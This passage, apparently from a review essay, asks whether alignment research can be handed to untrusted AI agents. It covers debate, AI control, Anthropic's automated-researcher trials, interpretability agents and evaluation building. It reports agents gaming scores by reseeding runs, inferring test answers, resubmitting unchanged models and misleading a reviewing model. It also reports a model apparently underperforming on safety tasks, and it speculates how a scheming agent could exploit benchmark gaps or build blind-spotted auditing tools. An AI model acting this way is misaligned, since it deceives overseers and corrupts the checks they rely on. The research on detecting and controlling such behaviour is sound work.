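*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage,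 and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful improvement for safety research, where accepting a bad result can do more harm than rejecting a good one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, also found that an extra turn gave no advantage with its usual judge, but a clear one with a weaker judge.

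In much empirical alignment research, a critic can point to something the judge can check, such as a bug or a scenario the agent left out. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to fuzzier work, where the judge may have no way to test an objection.

Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater makes an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope to prevent this with a form of debate in which one side breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. This method works only when small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer.

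Scheming models might also avoid arguments that would win the debate but reveal something they want to hide. Developers would need evidence that the models are not holding back in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably.

### AI control

AI control assumes that a model may be scheming as effectively as its abilities allow, and aims to keep it from causing serious harm even then. People therefore do not have to establish the model's goals first. Redwood Research contrasts this with deference, in which people trust an AI system with the work and would be in danger if it were hostile.

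Laboratories can use control measures for most tasks and rely on a model's judgement for a few that they cannot check. Even with control measures, they still have to judge the research, because a model that is prevented from doing damage can make an honest mistake. Redwood Research also expects control to become infeasible once AI systems are capable enough.

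## Can experiments scored by a metric be delegated?

Metric-scored tasks look like the safest research to give to an untrusted agent, because a computer can score the result without relying on anything the agent says. Anthropic published two trials of such tasks in 2026. In both trials, the agents outscored human researchers, but some of the agents cheated.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

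The April trial dealt with weak-to-strong supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak teacher model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a stronger student with four billion. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chatbot replies. During training, the student saw the teacher's choices, some of them wrong, but never the correct answers.

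The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on the correct answers would score 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 64.6% and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000. Anthropic reports the same figures in its summary. The comparison is uneven because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only about 112 hours, and the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

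The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. The agents then chose their own experiments and shared code and findings on a forum. Agents without starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the human score.

One of the agents' methods estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the likely mistakes using the strong model's own predictions, and trained the student on the corrected answers. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues could still follow methods like this, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That fits Leike's claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, although the researchers had already used the score to choose which methods to read. Wen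 and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could not see the correct answers to the test. However, they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time, which let them optimise against the test itself. Because training is partly random, the same method gives slightly different results each time. In an extreme case, one agent took advantage of this by training many students with different random starting points, keeping the one that scored highest and using it to train the next generation. Other agents used the returned scores to work out the answers to individual test questions.

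In a programming task, the models had to judge whether code was correct. Some agents ran the code, which is a sensible way to check a program but showed nothing about how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Anthropic reports that it detected the cheating and disqualified the entries involved.

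When agents choose a method from many attempts by its score on a test, that score tends to be too high, even if the agents didn't cheat. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task on mathematics and programming as well. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the best human score on programming. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse, because it relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

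Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so we don't know how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the strong model's opinion was too crude. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data the agents worked with.

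### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents problems closer to everyday alignment work. The agents had to train small models to stop ten bad behaviors, including flattering users, lying under pressure, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not change its reasoning to fit them. A second copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as the bans on using test data and copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator.

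For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(score after training − score before training) ÷ (1 − score before training)

One test of invented facts started at a score of 0.577, which left a gap of 0.423 to a perfect score of 1. Training that raised the score to 0.80 would close 0.223 of that gap, or about 53%. The evaluator then combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for a failure by taking their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. If it made no progress on one of them, the geometric mean would be zero.

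This design prevented some of the kinds of cheating seen in April, because the agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the small model's score on a held-out benchmark.

The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to try to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised against a single benchmark instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

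### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents found something better than the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal but never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value.

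The agents' lead also depends on which human score they are compared with. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. But the best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. The two methods were similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly.

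Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their results. This is evidence that agents can search for methods without much guidance once somebody has defined the problem and built the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

### A trial on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training.

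The winning set had only about 2,400 examples. If this result holds up, a weaker model could do a useful part of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the test covered only the same ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising against Petri, which had been an independent test in the main study. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

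### Cheating and a change of title

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to check the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and it flagged 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts did more than one of these things. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

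The low rate is encouraging, but the monitor found cheating largely because the agents wrote about it in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The monitor was also a copy of the model it was checking, so it might have missed cheating that the agents did not recognise as cheating.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner first titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later renamed it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The first version said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works, while the later version says that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance do. The first version also reported that the methods preserved general abilities, which the later one changes to "largely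 preserves". The introduction and discussion do not explain the new title, but all three edits make the claim more modest. The later wording is accurate, since people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded many of the answers.

### What happens without a fixed metric

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the August study, and had six days and $3,000 for model usage.

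The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but gave one finished paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents abandoned good ideas too early. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they did not work, concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion a huge leap.

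The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers' accuracy is unknown, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers.

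Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had manipulated results to make a paper look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error. Two papers are too few to show that agents cheat less when they have no metric to improve, but they do show that honest research can still be useless to the people who delegated it.

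The experiment has other limits. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. However, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures.

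The contrast with the August study is still informative because the same model did well in Anthropic's trials and badly in Kirgis and colleagues' study. In Anthropic's trials, people had already decided what to measure and how much improvement would count. Kirgis and colleagues left those decisions to the agents, who made poor ones.

### Does a good score make an untrusted model safe to use?

In November 2026, frmsaul proposed a large benchmark of alignment tasks with numerical scores, provisionally named AISafetyResearchBench. It does not exist yet. The tasks might include finding a flaw that examiners have planted in a model, or making a model harder to trick into giving harmful help. frmsaul argues that people can delegate such tasks even to potentially untrusted models, because anyone can measure how well the model did. frmsaul also accepts that people must still choose the metrics, and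 that it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working in smarter models.

The argument holds for the score itself, since an agent cannot use persuasion to get a good result on a well-guarded test. But even when the score is accurate, the work can have a serious fault that the test does not measure.

In the August study, for example, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow precise instructions. The best methods for all ten failures lowered the instruction-following score, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods did not degrade capabilities, but according to the paper's appendix, the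 check only rules out a collapse.

Another gap is that the study's deception benchmarks, including the held-out one, only test whether a model lies under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate problem that a fix for lying under pressure may not solve. A model could therefore do well on every deception test in the study and still lie whenever a user told it to.

A scheming agent could deliberately look for gaps like these, which an honest agent would leave only by accident. It could train a model to behave well on every benchmark but badly in some situation that none of them covers. The scores would be correct, and people would learn very little from inspecting the trained model's billions of weights. They could learn more from the training data. One person, spending two minutes on each example, would need 80 hours to read all 2,400 that Sonnet 5 produced, although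 reading an example does not always show what a model will learn from it.

A score also measures only what the agent delivers. In November 2026, OpenAI described an experiment with pairs of programming tasks that had the same technical content, one presented as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. According to OpenAI figures quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

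frmsaul calls this sandbagging and suggests that a good benchmark could help detect it. But IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, relates that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategic motive and thinks excessive caution the likeliest cause. Whatever the cause, a researcher who saw only the lower score might conclude that a promising idea does not work. Metrics therefore protect people better against exaggerated success than against work that an agent quietly left undone.

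### Which protections make the work delegable

Hidden scoring keeps the test data and the scoring program out of the agent's reach, so the agent cannot invent its results or train on the answers. It gives less protection when the agent can request scores repeatedly, as the April trial showed. Returning fewer or less precise scores would reveal less about the test, but would also give an honest agent less to learn from.

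A fresh test, which people run after the agents have finished, has to differ enough from the original to expose methods that work on only one set of data. In April, test problems from a different source or of a different difficulty did not expose some shortcuts in mathematics and programming, because the shortcuts worked on those problems too. A test also stops being fresh once people use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to select methods for further testing, so they relied on Petri for an independent result.

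An independent rerun, with new code and a newly trained model, can expose a lucky starting point or a step that the agent left out of its paper. It also means nobody has to use the model the agent trained. Reruns take little compute for experiments as small as those in the August study, where retraining the best method for each of the ten failures three times would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor. They would take far more compute for failures that appear only when an agent has worked for days.

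With all these protections in place, people can accept a claim such as "this method reduced lying on these tests in these small models" even if they don't trust the agent that found the method. They can let untrusted agents search for such methods, as long as the computers the agents use are secure. They still have to decide for themselves whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the result will hold for a more capable model.

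Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 shows why that last judgement needs its own evidence. The method had worked well on small models but did not help Sonnet 4, and Anthropic found this out only because it could measure the same ability in the larger model. If the method had given Sonnet 4 a rare fault that no benchmark covered, the trial would probably not have revealed it.

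## Can interpretability experiments be delegated?

Interpretability researchers typically claim that a pattern in a model's activations represents a concept, or that a component of the network causes a behaviour. Activations are the lists of numbers a model's layers produce as it processes text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and a circuit as a part of the network that carries out a recognisable procedure, such as copying.

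Interpretability claims are harder to score than the training methods in Anthropic's trials, because nobody has a verified account of how an ordinary model works inside to check them against. But researchers can change any number inside a model and run it again, which gives them far better experimental access than neuroscientists have to the brain.

### Testing a "deception direction"

Suppose an untrusted agent reports that it has found the direction for deception in a model. It recorded the model's activations during lies and during honest answers, then subtracted one average from the other:

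v = (average activation when lying) − (average activation when honest)

The agent scores a new statement by taking the dot product of the activation and v. The agent claims that a high score means the model is lying.

The strongest check on whether a direction v represents deception is to predict how changing the activations will affect the model's behaviour, and then change them. Adding v should make the model lie more and subtracting it should make the model lie less, while a random direction of the same size should do neither. If these predictions hold, v affects lying in the situations tested, but it may not represent deception. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) trained 56 models to hide a known behaviour and tried adding a direction meant to make them more honest. The models often confessed to faults they did not have. An agent using this tool identified the hidden behaviour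 in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the models.

People can also test v in cases where they know the model is lying. For example, they can train a model to conceal a password and check whether v gives a high score when the model denies knowing it. However, this training may leave a trace that would be missing from a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

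A weaker check is whether v predicts which statements are lies in conversations the agent has never seen. If it does, v tracks something that accompanies lying, but that might only be a topic. For example, v might represent money if most of the lies in the agent's data were about money. People can test for this by including honest statements about money in the new conversations, but they also need an independent way to tell lies from honest mistakes.

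A plausible written explanation is the weakest evidence. The agent might show twenty high-scoring passages that all seem to involve lies, along with a clear explanation of how the model represents deception. This gives people a reason to test the claim, but the agent chose the passages, and readers who expect to see deception will tend to find it.

This ranking is only a guide, since accurate predictions across thousands of new conversations may be more convincing than an intervention on ten prompts. Even if v passes every check, a low score does not show that a model is honest, because the model may represent some kinds of deception in ways that v does not capture.

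### Pfau's case for automation

Jacob Pfau argues in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* that AI systems are likely to make useful progress in interpretability once they can do well-defined, month-long tasks about as well as scientists at leading laboratories. He counts any method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and does better than studying the model's behaviour alone, even if it looks nothing like current methods.

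Pfau starts from the idea that a good interpretability method should help predict a model's behaviour with less work. For example, researchers may want to know how well a model could do on a test with the best possible prompt. They could try an enormous number of prompts, but someone who understood the model's internals might estimate the answer much faster. He thinks researchers can write many such tasks without first making progress in interpretability. They can then score any new method by how much it helps, and let agents search for methods with higher scores.

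In his design, one agent develops a method and a separate agent applies it to tasks that the developer never saw. The method's reward for each task depends on how much it improves the answer and how much computation it saves. In a simplified form, this is

(accuracy with the method − accuracy without it) + c × (computation without it − computation with it)

where c sets the value of saving computation. The computation needed to analyse the model in the first place does not count, because the same analysis serves every task. A trick that works on only one task earns little, so the developer has to find structure in the model that is useful for many of them. Pfau expects about 25 tasks to be enough.

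The argument depends on automatic verification because agents may try thousands of methods, far more than people could judge. Researchers can find the right answers to the tasks by brute force, which takes a lot of compute but has to be done only once. Pfau rules out using an AI model as the judge because agents optimising against it would learn its biases rather than facts about the network.

The same requirement limits what Pfau expects agents to achieve. Much of the research on corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, consists of finding a precise definition. Nobody can write a good score for that work in advance, because doing so would require already having the definition. Pfau therefore makes no similar forecast for corrigibility or power-seeking, and thinks automated interpretability may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives.

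He gives an example on each side of this line. A method that can estimate a model's best possible performance has probably found structures related to its abilities, which could help people distinguish deliberate sandbagging from ordinary failure. But if the training tasks use only short inputs, training does not reward the method for finding structures that represent a goal the model would pursue over a much longer period. The method could therefore score well and still miss long-term scheming.

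Pfau also thinks high scores may not bring much understanding. He gives a 5% chance to a full translation of the network into understandable parts, and a 35% chance to a partial translation that still explains much of its behaviour. He gives 25% to a collection of separate tools that offer no general insight, and 15% to an outcome where methods that study only behaviour win on every task. Other outcomes make up the remaining 20%.

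He estimates with 66% confidence that sometime between 2027 and 2030, agents will become able to develop whole new approaches to interpretability. He assumes that this requires handling tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days.

### Agents that explain circuits

Agents already run interpretability experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose hypotheses, choose from 32 interpretability methods, run the experiments and decide whether to continue.

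Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested how well an agent could explain the circuits of 84 small models, which follow known computer programs. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent received the circuit and example inputs and outputs, and had to work out what each component did. It observed a component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening on the model, with up to three attempts.

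The best agent assigned 79% of the 163 components to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for describing a whole circuit's task was 83%, but detailed descriptions of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but then failed to test them properly. For example, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code finished without an error.

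Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without requiring it to follow their steps. It described the circuits' tasks as accurately as the structured agent did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Someone who saw only the accuracy score would not know that about half of the explanations had not been tested causally.

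The agents were less consistent on a natural model. Khan and colleagues asked them to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one correctly and got seven wrong. Gemini had been the best at describing tasks in the artificial circuits, but in Llama it often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but it shows that an agent can do well on artificial circuits and still do badly on a natural one.

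Scoring agents against published research on natural models creates another problem, because the agents may already know the findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits from six earlier studies, and used GPT-5 to match its explanations to the human ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known circuit without having it run any experiments, it listed the components and their roles from memory, and GPT-5 recalled the circuit too.

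This was easy to overlook because Claude had not mentioned recognising the circuit, usually used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. It could also guess plausible explanations for circuits it showed no sign of remembering. To test whether Claude used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy changed little at moderate levels but fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory may therefore explain part of the result, but not all of it.

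The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but it attended most to that position in only 42% of 150 new examples. Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't rely on human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. By this measure, the agent grouped components better than chance but usually worse than the experts. The test can show that two components belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

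### Agents that search for hidden goals

An agent can also use interpretability tools to investigate a whole model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that searched for a goal researchers had planted in a model and trained it to keep secret. The agent succeeded in 13% of single investigations. It tended to fixate on early ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were important to these successes. Anthropic had used the same model while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on a new one.

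With rates this low, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose someone thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden goal, and the agent never reports a goal that isn't there. If one investigation finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1), or about 47%. If a pooled investigation finds nothing, it falls to about 37%. Both figures also assume the agent is honest and a natural goal would be as easy to find as the planted one.

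Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of planted behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and made ten guesses about each model. It received credit if another language model judged any of the ten to be right, so a success did not mean that the agent could tell which guess was right. It received no credit for finding any faults that nobody had planted.

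Whether interpretability tools helped the agent depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The models had learned their behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, and had received either milder or stronger training against confessing. With the milder training, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points for both groups.

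### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easy to find because of the way researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

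Interpretability tools still found some versions much more easily than others. The quirk was often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the model learned the quirk, not just on how good the tool is.

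Researchers can try to make models with planted behaviours more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of realism and finds that they correlate with how easily auditors can find the planted behaviour. But the study does not show that realism affects how easily the behaviour is found, and researchers who optimise for such measures could improve the scores without making the models more realistic.

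Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program that picked random numbers. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that one function returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only one of 30 answers after an agent renamed them "a" and "b".

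Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked other agents to predict whether a specific change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools that had worked well on planted behaviours. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor.

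Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted secret often shows up in a model's activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs often described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that altered a behaviour.

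The experiment did not let agents intervene on the models, because changing the prompt would have given them the answer. It therefore does not show whether tools that intervene on the models would have done better. It also covered only behaviours that people can explain by editing a prompt, which are the ones for which they need interpretability least.

Pfau's forecast is about methods that agents have yet to invent, so these results do not refute it. Like his proposed scoring, the experiment measures how much a tool helps an agent predict behaviour. It gives researchers a reason to include natural behaviours among the held-out tasks, because a score based only on planted behaviours could reward agents for building tools that detect traces of the planting.

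### When a model builds the tool that will examine it

A tool that misses natural faults does the most damage when people rely on it to decide whether a model is safe. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that its models privately recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody has an independent answer to check the results against. People would therefore have little chance of noticing if the tool were wrong.

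Models already help make interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training Claude to explain its own activations in ordinary language. One part of the system turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. Anthropic reports that the tool revealed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task.

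But a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. Training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The text can apparently encode the information needed for reconstruction in a way that doesn't match its literal meaning. The tool was more robust to milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to the guesses.

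Even an honest agent could build a tool with a blind spot if it had only planted examples to work with. A scheming agent could do this deliberately, by building a tool that detects every planted secret but describes the agent's own hidden objective as something harmless.

If a model and its successor shared a hidden objective, an interpretability tool built by the older model might miss it in both. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. In the paper's experiment, a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

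People can reduce this risk by having another team prepare the test models with training methods that the agent does not know. They can also choose simpler tools, which are easier to check. Anyone can recalculate the direction v from the recorded activations, but a language model that explains activations is almost as hard to inspect as the model it examines. Neither precaution provides ground-truth labels for natural deception, so people should not let an untrusted model build the only tool they can use to clear it or its successor.

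### Work that people can still delegate

An untrusted agent can safely suggest hypotheses for others to test, as long as the computers it uses are secure. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditing agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this. People could repeat the test by asking the model for advice and counting how often it recommends bottled water.

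Interpretability tools may add less to this work than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which Anthropic's natural language autoencoders had helped to explain a behaviour. In one, Claude answered an English question in Russian because some of its training data paired translated questions with answers in the original language. The researchers found that Claude Opus could guess the explanation in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. A lab might therefore get many of the same ideas from an agent without giving it access to a model's internals.

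Agents can also run large numbers of experiments that others can repeat. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2, and anyone with access to the model could make the same change to the prompt and recount the results. The original measurements do not depend on whether the agent's explanation is right. Khan and colleagues recommend accepting an explanation of a circuit only after it passes a causal test, and keeping failed or incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

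An agent can still mislead people by leaving out the hypotheses that matter most, so people need ideas from other sources too.

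## Can the building of evaluations be delegated?

Researchers use evaluations to decide which training methods work and whether a model is safe to release, so a flawed evaluation can do more damage than a flawed experiment. Building an evaluation involves choosing what to measure, writing the scenarios, building the model's environment, writing the grader and interpreting the scores. People can check the scenarios, environment and grader fairly well, but they have much less evidence for judging whether the evaluation measures the right thing or whether the scores have been interpreted correctly.

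### The parts of the work

Suppose a laboratory asks an untrusted model to build a test of whether a coding agent hides its own mistakes. The model first has to decide what counts as hiding. An agent that deletes a customer's file and then denies it is clearly hiding something. Experts may disagree about an agent that mentions the deletion on page nine of a long report, and they can't determine by experiment which definition they should use.

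Once people have settled on a definition, they can check whether each scenario fits it, but a slant across the whole set is harder to notice. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. Classifying a large set of questions revealed this pattern, which reading a single question would not have done.

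The environment consists of the files, programs and tools that the tested model can use. People can run it, try a correct solution and a deliberately wrong one, and look for shortcuts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. An inspector who knew to check those histories could have found the solutions before any model did.

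The grader is the program or model that turns a record of what happened into a score. People can grade a sample of the records themselves and see how often they agree with the grader.

Finally, someone has to interpret the scores. The rate at which a coding agent hides its mistakes depends heavily on which scenarios the builder chose. If the rate was 3%, adding an equal number of scenarios that give the agent no reason to hide mistakes would cut it to 1.5% without changing the agent. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) warns for this reason that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A laboratory that is about to release a model needs more than a comparison, because a model can be better than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

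### Cotton-Barratt's three types of work

In his November 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three types. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, based on an existing idea of the goal. Conceptual research improves that idea of the goal, including how to measure progress towards it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

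Cotton-Barratt counts designing metrics as conceptual work, even though researchers now do it alongside their experiments, because AI could easily take over the experiments without taking over the metric design. He expects agents to learn to run alignment experiments without any special effort, since the skills are much the same as those needed for experiments that make AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress.

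He concludes that specifying good metrics becomes more valuable as agents get better at improving whatever number people give them. This is convincing for the choice of what to measure. But he puts all benchmark design in the conceptual group, which is too broad for deciding what to delegate, because a programmer can do some of that work, such as finding an answer key left in a folder, without a theory of honesty.

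### How Petri and Bloom build tests

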